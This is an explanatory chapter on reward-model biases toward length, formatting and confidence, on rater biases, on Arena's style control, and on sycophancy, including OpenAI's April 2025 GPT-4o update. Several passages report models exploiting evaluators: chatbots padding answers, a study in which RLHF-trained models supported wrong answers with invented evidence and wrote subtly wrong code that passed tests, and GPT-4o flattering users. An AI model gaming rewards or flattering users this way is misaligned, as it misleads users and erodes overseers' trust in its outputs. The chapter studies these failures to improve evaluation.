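A chatbot that says goodbye because farewells earn hearts has learned a quirk of one kind of data. Length, bold text and a confident tone, however, go with higher scores in reward models trained on very different data. Some of these are surface features in the strict sense, since a program can count words or asterisks without understanding the text.

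### How a surface feature enters the score

The responses that people pick have slightly more of a feature such as length than the ones they reject, partly because raters tend to like longer answers. The reward model learns this association, because length is much easier to detect than a wrong fact. Reinforcement learning then produces responses with far more of the feature than the responses people compared, and extra length stops being a sign of quality.

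*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the first two steps on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack pairs answers from technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as better. RLCD pairs responses that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

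By the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, a reward model whose only input was which response was longer would best fit the preference data by scoring the longer one ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher on WebGPT and 0.54 points higher on RLCD. Those gaps are modest, but when the researchers trained real reward models and scored eight responses to the same prompt, length and score had an average correlation of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

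The reward models seem to have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy examples. During training, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed near zero on most comparisons, so the models learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer response usually scored higher, and this was also true of most comparisons that the models got confidently wrong.

A toy case shows why this matters more in training than in testing. Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus 0.2 points for every 100 words (the numbers are invented):

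| Response | Words | Quality | Length term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Correct and concise | 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| B. Wrong and concise | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| C. Correct and padded | 400 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| D. Wrong and heavily padded | 800 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If two responses that people compare differ by about 50 words, the length term shifts the gap between their scores by 0.1. This changes their order only when they are almost equally good, so the reward model agrees with raters nearly as often as a perfect one would. However, a chatbot in training can gain 0.6 points by adding 300 words to any answer, while gaining as much through quality requires different knowledge for each prompt. Padding raises C's score above A's, and enough padding raises even the wrong answer D above the correct answer A.

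### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter language models against each reward model. To separate length from everything else, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
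| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among responses of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain from training came from longer responses. Few WebGPT or Stack responses from before and after training were similar in length, so those comparisons rest on limited data. The researchers repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept responses shorter. The shares of the gain that did not come from length were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were already close to the length limit before training.

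The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The length formula won 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, about the same as the learned reward models, which won 58%, 58% and 63% after training on up to 100,000 comparisons.

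Language models, not people, judged these responses, and they may favour length too. But length alone doesn't explain the length-trained model's wins. The longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively.

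One remedy for length bias is to discard comparisons until longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. This removed the correlation between length and score on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD. It also lowered the reward models' accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on all three datasets, leaving the WebGPT model at 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The outcome was best on Stack, where the language model trained with the reward model from the balanced data wrote shorter answers than before training, and the simulated raters preferred them to answers from the usual method 57% of the time.

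### Style against correctness in RM-Bench

A reward model's average accuracy can hide a preference for length, because the better response is often also the longer one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that separates quality from length. In its opening example, a question about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. The false sentence got 4.66 when it also had a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

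The benchmark has 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, and people or automatic checks confirmed which were right. It then produced three versions of each: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In the chat portion, the short versions averaged 40 tokens and the others more than 350. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons:

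| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right response has the richer style in Easy comparisons, and the wrong response does in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, so the gap between a model's Easy and Hard scores measures how much it relies on style. Its Normal score measures how well it judges content.

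In 2024 the reward model with the best average got 46.6% of Hard comparisons right, below the 50% expected from guessing. On Hard comparisons in mathematics it managed only 28.4%. Scores have risen a great deal since then. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained new reward models on 26 million comparisons selected from a pool of 40 million, and *Skill-RM* (2026) uses a general language model as the evaluator:

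| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | – | – | – | 92.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | – | – | – | 91.5 |

The average is the mean of the three splits, so a model that averages 92.8 must score at least 78.4 on Hard, even with perfect scores on the other two. The claim that reward models do worse than chance when style is misleading therefore no longer holds for the best ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still scores more than 20 points lower on Hard than on Easy.

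Much of the new Skywork models' improvement came from how the developers chose the labels, a process that made the labels depend less on what looks good at a glance. Annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging either. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the annotators' verdicts as examples. Each round focused on the kinds of comparison the current reward model got wrong.

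Among four reward models trained on different datasets, those with higher accuracy on Hard comparisons in chat produced chatbots whose benchmark results depended less on length and formatting. This is some evidence of a link, but four models are too few to establish how strong it is.

### Newer models that penalise length

A reward model can also err in the other direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and an older one based on the small language model DeBERTa. They had a language model write three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally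 often with or without the padding.

None of the five did. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this over-correction to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

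A reward model that over-corrects for length on one kind of text may still favour length on another, so a single figure for "length bias" can mislead. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rose with length (Spearman correlation 0.27).

Other biases were more uniform. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Scores also correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models' writing. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

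To correct for length, the researchers took the vectors that a reward model computes for padded answers and for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from the vector h of every response before the final layer scored it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers in both kinds of model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points. When the reward models had to pick the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach worked for hedging but not for agreement with the user or for the models' writing styles.

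### Bias substitution

Removing one feature from the score leaves the chatbot under the same pressure to raise it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that training then turns to whatever other features still pay. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork reward model that averages 92.8 on RM-Bench, and subtracted a penalty for length:

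reward = score − λ · tokens / 100

They ran this four times for each of three values of λ:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

After training with a length penalty, the model gave shorter responses, as the researchers intended, but it also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and agreement with the user did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

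Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a length penalty discourages hedges, which reward models already score low. That fits the rise in confidence, but it is less clear that it explains the much larger drop in accuracy. A small model penalised for length may also leave out reasoning that would have helped it reach the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

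The researchers also prove a more general result about reward-model benchmarks, which use a fixed set of responses, while the harm occurs in responses that the chatbot writes after training. They construct four cases in which any score computed from the fixed set is the same. In the first, the correction works. In the second, it works but also strengthens a second bias. In the third, it shifts the pressure to another feature without improving quality, and in the fourth, it removes too much. The cases differ only in the language model that training starts from.

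One published correction for length bias estimates how scores depend on length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. On one set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chatbot's developer chooses among responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation became negative for all four recent reward models. The correction also reduced the accuracy of the mathematics answers selected by one reward model by 3.6 points.

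Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models' biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, although two of these falls appeared only when Lamparth's team repeated the tests. Twelve found that quality improved after optimisation but did not track other features well enough. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality after optimisation. Lamparth's team recommends optimising against the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different language models, and tracking confidence and agreement with the user as well as length.

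### Edits to the model and to its data

Several other methods from 2026 try to remove style from the score more precisely. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. It compared 500 responses with and without Markdown and found the ten features that responded most consistently to the formatting. A similar feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. It then set those ten features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

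In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida describe a method called CIRM. They looked for neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. They then fixed each one at its median value so that it couldn't contribute to the difference between two responses. The edit affected less than 2% of the neurons.

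The third method changes the training data instead. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate how the model would change if each training comparison counted for more. They take many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. If the copies that fit a certain comparison better also do better on Hard pairs, giving that comparison more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The estimate is a covariance,

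susceptibility = −Cov( benchmark loss, loss on the comparison − average training loss )

taken over the altered copies. The researchers calculate weights intended to raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy, then train again from the start. One version uses a target for each of the three splits, and a finer one sets separate targets for five subject areas.

These are the changes on RM-Bench in percentage points. The table also includes two simpler corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested on the same 7-billion-parameter reward model as CIRM, a fixed length penalty and the subtraction of a length trend:

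| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, mean of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| CIRM, 2B model | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| CIRM, 7B model | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Length penalty, 7B model | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Length trend, 7B model | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | −0.1 |
| Reweighted data, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
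| Reweighted data, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |

Large gains on Hard come with losses on Easy. In the toy case, the length term helps when the right answer is longer and hurts when it is shorter, so removing it should bring both splits towards Normal. Some loss on Easy is therefore expected and is not a fault. But the length trend overcorrected the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving it with 80.1% on Hard and 59.6% on Easy, which means that it now penalised richer style. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the same correction brought all three splits to between 67% and 70%, close to the ideal.

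Normal accuracy barely changed under any of these methods. They stop style from overriding the model's judgment of content but do little to improve that judgment. The Qwen-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 11 points higher on Normal than the best model of 2024. The two differ in their underlying language model as well as their data, so this isn't a clean comparison, but better labels seem to improve the judgment of content in a way that edits can't.

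CIRM largely avoided the loss on Easy but gained very little on Hard. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a plain length penalty improved overall accuracy more than CIRM did on both RM-Bench and the older RewardBench. On RewardBench, the penalty added 3.0 points, compared with 0.1 for CIRM.

The reweighting method took its targets from RM-Bench, so any loss of accuracy is better measured on other benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the version with three targets lost 1.4 points and the finer version lost 4.3. The three-target version also did badly on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed the cause by removing them. The weights they calculated for a 9-billion-parameter model also worked on versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

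The fourth method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), chooses corrections to suit the texts. It prepares one edit to the reward model's final layer for each of several features, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Given a new dataset, it ranks the edits by how strongly scores vary with each feature and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't need data on which responses people preferred.

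Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 52.5% to 60.8%. On real Chatbot Arena choices where style conflicts with the person's preference, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still about chance. The score on a third bias benchmark rose by 6.9 points. All three benchmarks focus on bias, so they don't show how much the edits reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons. To limit that reduction, the method chooses the strongest edit for each feature that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out data within a fixed limit. Chatbots trained with an edited reward model were less wordy at similar quality, according to Claude Sonnet 5.

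### When length and structure help readers

A longer answer often contains more information, and headings help a reader find the relevant part. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrections for length failed on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

*SteerRM* describes a correction that probably removed something useful. The researchers took formatting features found in one reward model and switched them off in another, Tulu. Accuracy rose by 28.4 points on Hard comparisons but fell by 10.4 on Normal ones, and average accuracy fell by 6.5. Responses in a Normal comparison have the same style, so removing a pure style preference shouldn't have affected accuracy there. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu had used these features to assess clarity and structure.

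The same disagreement affects how people judge a correction's results. Shinoda and colleagues trained a chatbot on preferences from the 7-billion-parameter reward model, with and without the length penalty. The penalty made responses about a fifth shorter and lowered the chatbot's win rate from 49.7% to 46.9%. When win rates were statistically adjusted for length, the penalty instead raised the rate from 37.8% to 44.0%. Whether the penalty improved the chatbot therefore depends on whether the extra length deserved credit.

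A feature may go with higher scores because it accompanies quality, so only an experiment can show whether a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran such experiments on text classifiers by rewriting inputs to remove a suspicious pattern while keeping the meaning. In a dataset on logical inference, one classifier relied on nine of the ten patterns that predicted the answer, and another relied on only six. In a sentiment dataset, they found patterns that predicted the label but none that the classifier used.

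A second comparison separates a bias from a legitimate preference by checking whether careful readers also change their verdict when only the feature changes. If the score moves and the readers' verdict doesn't, the feature is a bias. If both move in the same direction, the reward model has learned a real preference, though it may still give it too much weight. Fein and colleagues applied a version of this test to mathematics, where padding can't make a wrong answer right. They allowed length to affect scores as long as it didn't lead a model to choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

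The test is much harder to apply to an essay or to advice, because adding words without content is padding, which readers may rightly dislike, and adding content changes the quality along with the length. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two resulting kinds of over-correction. A developer can weaken a correction that is simply too strong. But if the feature was partly a sign of quality, removing it also removes real information, and weakening the correction usually doesn't fix that.

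### What changes from overlap metrics

Extra length inflates many reward models' scores, as stock phrases and common words inflate BLEU and ROUGE scores. Comparing a text with a reference limits some of these tricks. For example, once a summary is longer than its reference, each added word that doesn't match lowers BLEU's precision. When a reward model scores a response without a reference, the only limits on length are what the model learned about excess and any penalty the developer adds.

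The damage from reward models is also harder to see than the damage from ROUGE. When Paulus and colleagues trained a summarisation model on ROUGE, its summaries broke into fragments that any reader would notice. A chatbot that has learned to write 230 tokens where 100 would do, or to stop hedging, still writes fluent and well-organised text, which readers may prefer until they check the facts.

BLEU had no direct way to reward tone, confidence or layout, which are properties of a whole response. Anyone can work out from its fixed formula which outputs it favours. Finding out what a reward model favours takes experiments, and retraining can reverse those preferences. For example, padding raised the scores given by the DeBERTa model but lowered those given by its successors.

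## What human raters respond to

Reward models learn from people's choices to favour long, confident answers, and often exaggerate those preferences. A better reward model would exaggerate less, but it would still learn whatever the raters prefer. Someone who compares two answers quickly may pick one that they would reject after checking its facts or following its advice. In that case, even a reward model that predicted every choice correctly would train a chatbot towards the wrong goal.

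### Errors that overall ratings underweight

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what a single overall rating captures. Crowdworkers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as repetition, false statements and refusing a reasonable request.

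The researchers then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall ratings from the errors. This method gives each kind of error a weight that estimates how far the rating falls when the error is present, and it sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error had a weight above zero. Refusal lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less. The four with zero weight each occurred in under 1% of texts, so the study can't show that raters don't mind them.

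Refusals are easy to see, but false statements take work to find. Agreement between raters fits this explanation, at 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the low weight on factual errors doesn't prove that raters overlook them, because a reader may reasonably prefer a guide with one small mistake to no guide at all. Crowdworkers also supplied the error labels, and if they missed many factual errors, the weight would look smaller than it is.

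As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave it a lower overall score than the text beside it more than 97% of the time, and they correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first and then judge the individual errors in light of it.

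### Assertive answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts. Because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. A cautious tone led crowdworkers to report more factual errors than they did in texts written without special instructions, even though the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons depend on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

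Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This is consistent with preference training rewarding confidence, but the comparison covers only a few models, which differ in many other ways.

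### What people say they value and what they reward

Another way to check people's ratings is to compare them with what people say they want. For PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, researchers asked participants how much various qualities of AI answers mattered to them. The participants then held several conversations. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares 1,396 participants' stated priorities with their ratings of 29,347 answers.

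Participants said that helpfulness and factuality mattered most, giving them average scores of 90 and 89 out of 100. The survey didn't ask about length, yet length had the strongest association with ratings. These are some of the associations among answers to the same prompt, after adjusting for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen:

| Feature of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation | Did the survey ask about a matching quality? |
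|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | no |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 | yes, helpfulness |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | no |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | no |
| Few defects, such as broken-off text | +1.58 | yes, good writing |
| Words of caution | +0.05 | yes, safety |

Participants' preference for longer answers may have been sensible. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so an extra sentence could easily add something useful. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, though the study did not independently check whether they were.

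In later turns of a conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model. Chen and colleagues predicted which answer each person would prefer, using feature weights they had estimated from all participants' first-turn ratings. The predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, against 50% for guessing. With so many pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But two answers from one model tend to be alike, and the features left most of the choice unexplained.

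In a planned analysis, the researchers tested whether people who said a quality mattered more also gave more weight to a text feature meant to represent it. They found no reliable link on average. People may not know what drives their ratings, but the crudeness of the features could also explain the result. The feature for factuality, for example, was a count of numbers and capitalised words, which barely tracked how factual participants thought an answer was. When the researchers replaced the features with other participants' opinions of how strong each model was on a quality, people's stated priorities did predict their ratings.

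Participants also seemed to know what they wanted when the question was concrete. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. How they prioritized the survey's broad qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length. To learn whether a user likes long answers, a developer would therefore do better to ask about length than about "helpfulness".

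Neither the survey nor the ratings show what people would value on reflection. Participants filled in the survey before seeing any answers, and the study did not require them to check facts before rating.

### Style control in public voting

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a ranking of models. The two models' names stay hidden until the vote, and visitors can also choose a tie or "both are bad". A company can climb this ranking by making its model's answers longer, so the organisers developed an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley–Terry formula that also underlies reward models:

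P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βA − βB + γ·z)))

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ measures how much voters reward that difference. A program estimates all the strengths and γ together from the votes. For length, z starts from this ratio:

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, so a 20-token difference counts for more when the answers are short. Other terms cover headings, lists and bold text.

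Suppose, in an invented example, that A beats B in 60% of votes. Without style control, A's strength exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If A's answers are always longer than B's by enough to make γ·z equal 0.5, A's adjusted strength is 0.09 below B's. B now ranks higher, and the formula predicts that A would win only 48% of votes if their answers had the same style.

Li and colleagues published the first style-adjusted rankings in August 2024. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect of any style feature.

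Arena's ranking has used style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own votes. *RSI Arena* gives Arena's 2024 coefficient for length as 0.249. At that value, a model with a one-unit advantage on the rescaled length measure would win 56% of votes against an equally strong model. *RSI Arena*'s own estimates from two stages of voting are 0.169 and 0.394, but both are uncertain enough to be compatible with the older figure. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, found that style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July of that year.

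An effect of this size matters because the leading models have similar scores. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. With a 34-point gap, the first model should beat the fifteenth in about 55% of votes. If the 2024 coefficient still held, a one-unit advantage in length would add about 43 points before adjustment, which is more than that gap. Arena publishes text rankings both with and without style control.

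That comparison can't show which position is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. The adjustment then removes some credit the model deserved. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, finds that models with heavy formatting fell after adjustment but warns that this doesn't prove their original ranks were too high. It proposes showing voters identical content with randomly varied formatting to test whether the formatting itself wins votes. The effects of style may also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena turned off the default style control for answers based on web searches because style affected those votes differently.

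In some battles that began as ordinary chats, voters also favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena added terms to the formula to correct for both, and has also developed a control for how positive an answer sounds. Voters' standards may also have risen over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues from votes for fixed versions of models that people judged over many months.

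A public ranking also gives companies a reason to tune models for voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human preferences and had not made this clear enough. Arena promised to tighten its rules and publish results for the version Meta had released (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In July 2026, Arena began measuring factual accuracy directly instead of relying on style control to correct for persuasive but false answers. Programs extracted more than 1.3 million checkable claims from about 130,000 text battles, and search agents estimated the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims were true. Across models, accuracy correlated positively but only weakly with human preference. In an optional ranking that weights accuracy at 25%, OpenAI's models mostly rise, while Anthropic's mostly fall or stay level.

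Answers in these conversations made five claims on average, and voters had little chance to check them, so the weak correlation between accuracy and votes is unsurprising. The correlation depends on automatic fact-checking, though, and it doesn't mean that accuracy is irrelevant to voters, since a model that says little may make no false claims and still be unhelpful.

### Agreement with the user

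Whether a response agrees with the user depends on the user's views, unlike its length. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, even if it is untrue. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examines whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, using a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants.

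The researchers labelled the responses in each pair for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the chance that people preferred a response, with the other features held equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of preference. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, but in some tests both people and reward models chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

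Newer evidence suggests that raters sometimes prefer agreement because the user is right, which isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Anthropic's comparisons and two other collections, including Chatbot Arena's, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. On average, preferred responses validated the user only slightly more than rejected ones, and ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The effect also varied in size with the topic and how the data were collected, so training on human preferences doesn't encourage flattery in every case.

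A slight preference can still matter once training optimises for it, as the previous section showed for length. The same could be true of agreement, because a chatbot can agree with almost any user without knowing anything about the subject.

### Approval without correctness

People can disagree about which style readers should prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) avoids this problem by using tasks with known answers. The researchers used ordinary human-feedback methods to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. People then had roughly three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The researchers compared these judgments with the true answers, both for outputs produced before training and for those produced after.

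Training made people more likely to approve of the models' outputs but didn't make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for programming. If 50 out of 100 answers are wrong both before and after training, a rise of 24 points means that people accept about 12 more wrong answers, which raises approval by about 12 points even though the number of correct answers hasn't changed.

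The trained models had become better at passing people's checks. On reading questions, they supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On programming problems, they wrote partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators had thought of. These programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive, and methods for detecting models deliberately trained to deceive did not work on them.

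This experiment is stronger evidence of errors in human judgment than the studies of length and tone, because whether a program is correct doesn't depend on the reader's preferences. But the evaluators worked under a strict time limit. They would presumably have accepted fewer bad programs if they'd had a day and a debugger, so the error rates apply to quick judgments of hard tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

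Approval misled OpenAI on a much larger scale when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen:

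| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

With equal weights, training favours the honest reply. Shifting the weights slightly towards the thumbs reward makes training favour the other reply, even though both rewards still give each reply the same score as before.

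Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

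The trial with users was a poor check on this change because such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A model that had become more agreeable without becoming more useful could do well in both training and testing. Pombal and colleagues found a similar problem in translation, which they call metric interference, though it involved a learned metric rather than human reactions.

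OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company itself. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs reward. Meta's later experiment with heart reactions makes the explanation more plausible, because it varied only the weight of the user-feedback reward.

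After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give feedback.

### Ways to improve the verdicts

The clearest evidence is that ratings vary with who gives them. Crowdworkers and experts hardly agreed about the summaries in *SummEval*. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate the top systems from the 2020 translation competition, and their ranking differed substantially from the crowdworkers'. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But they also used a different rating method, MQM, and saw the whole document, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

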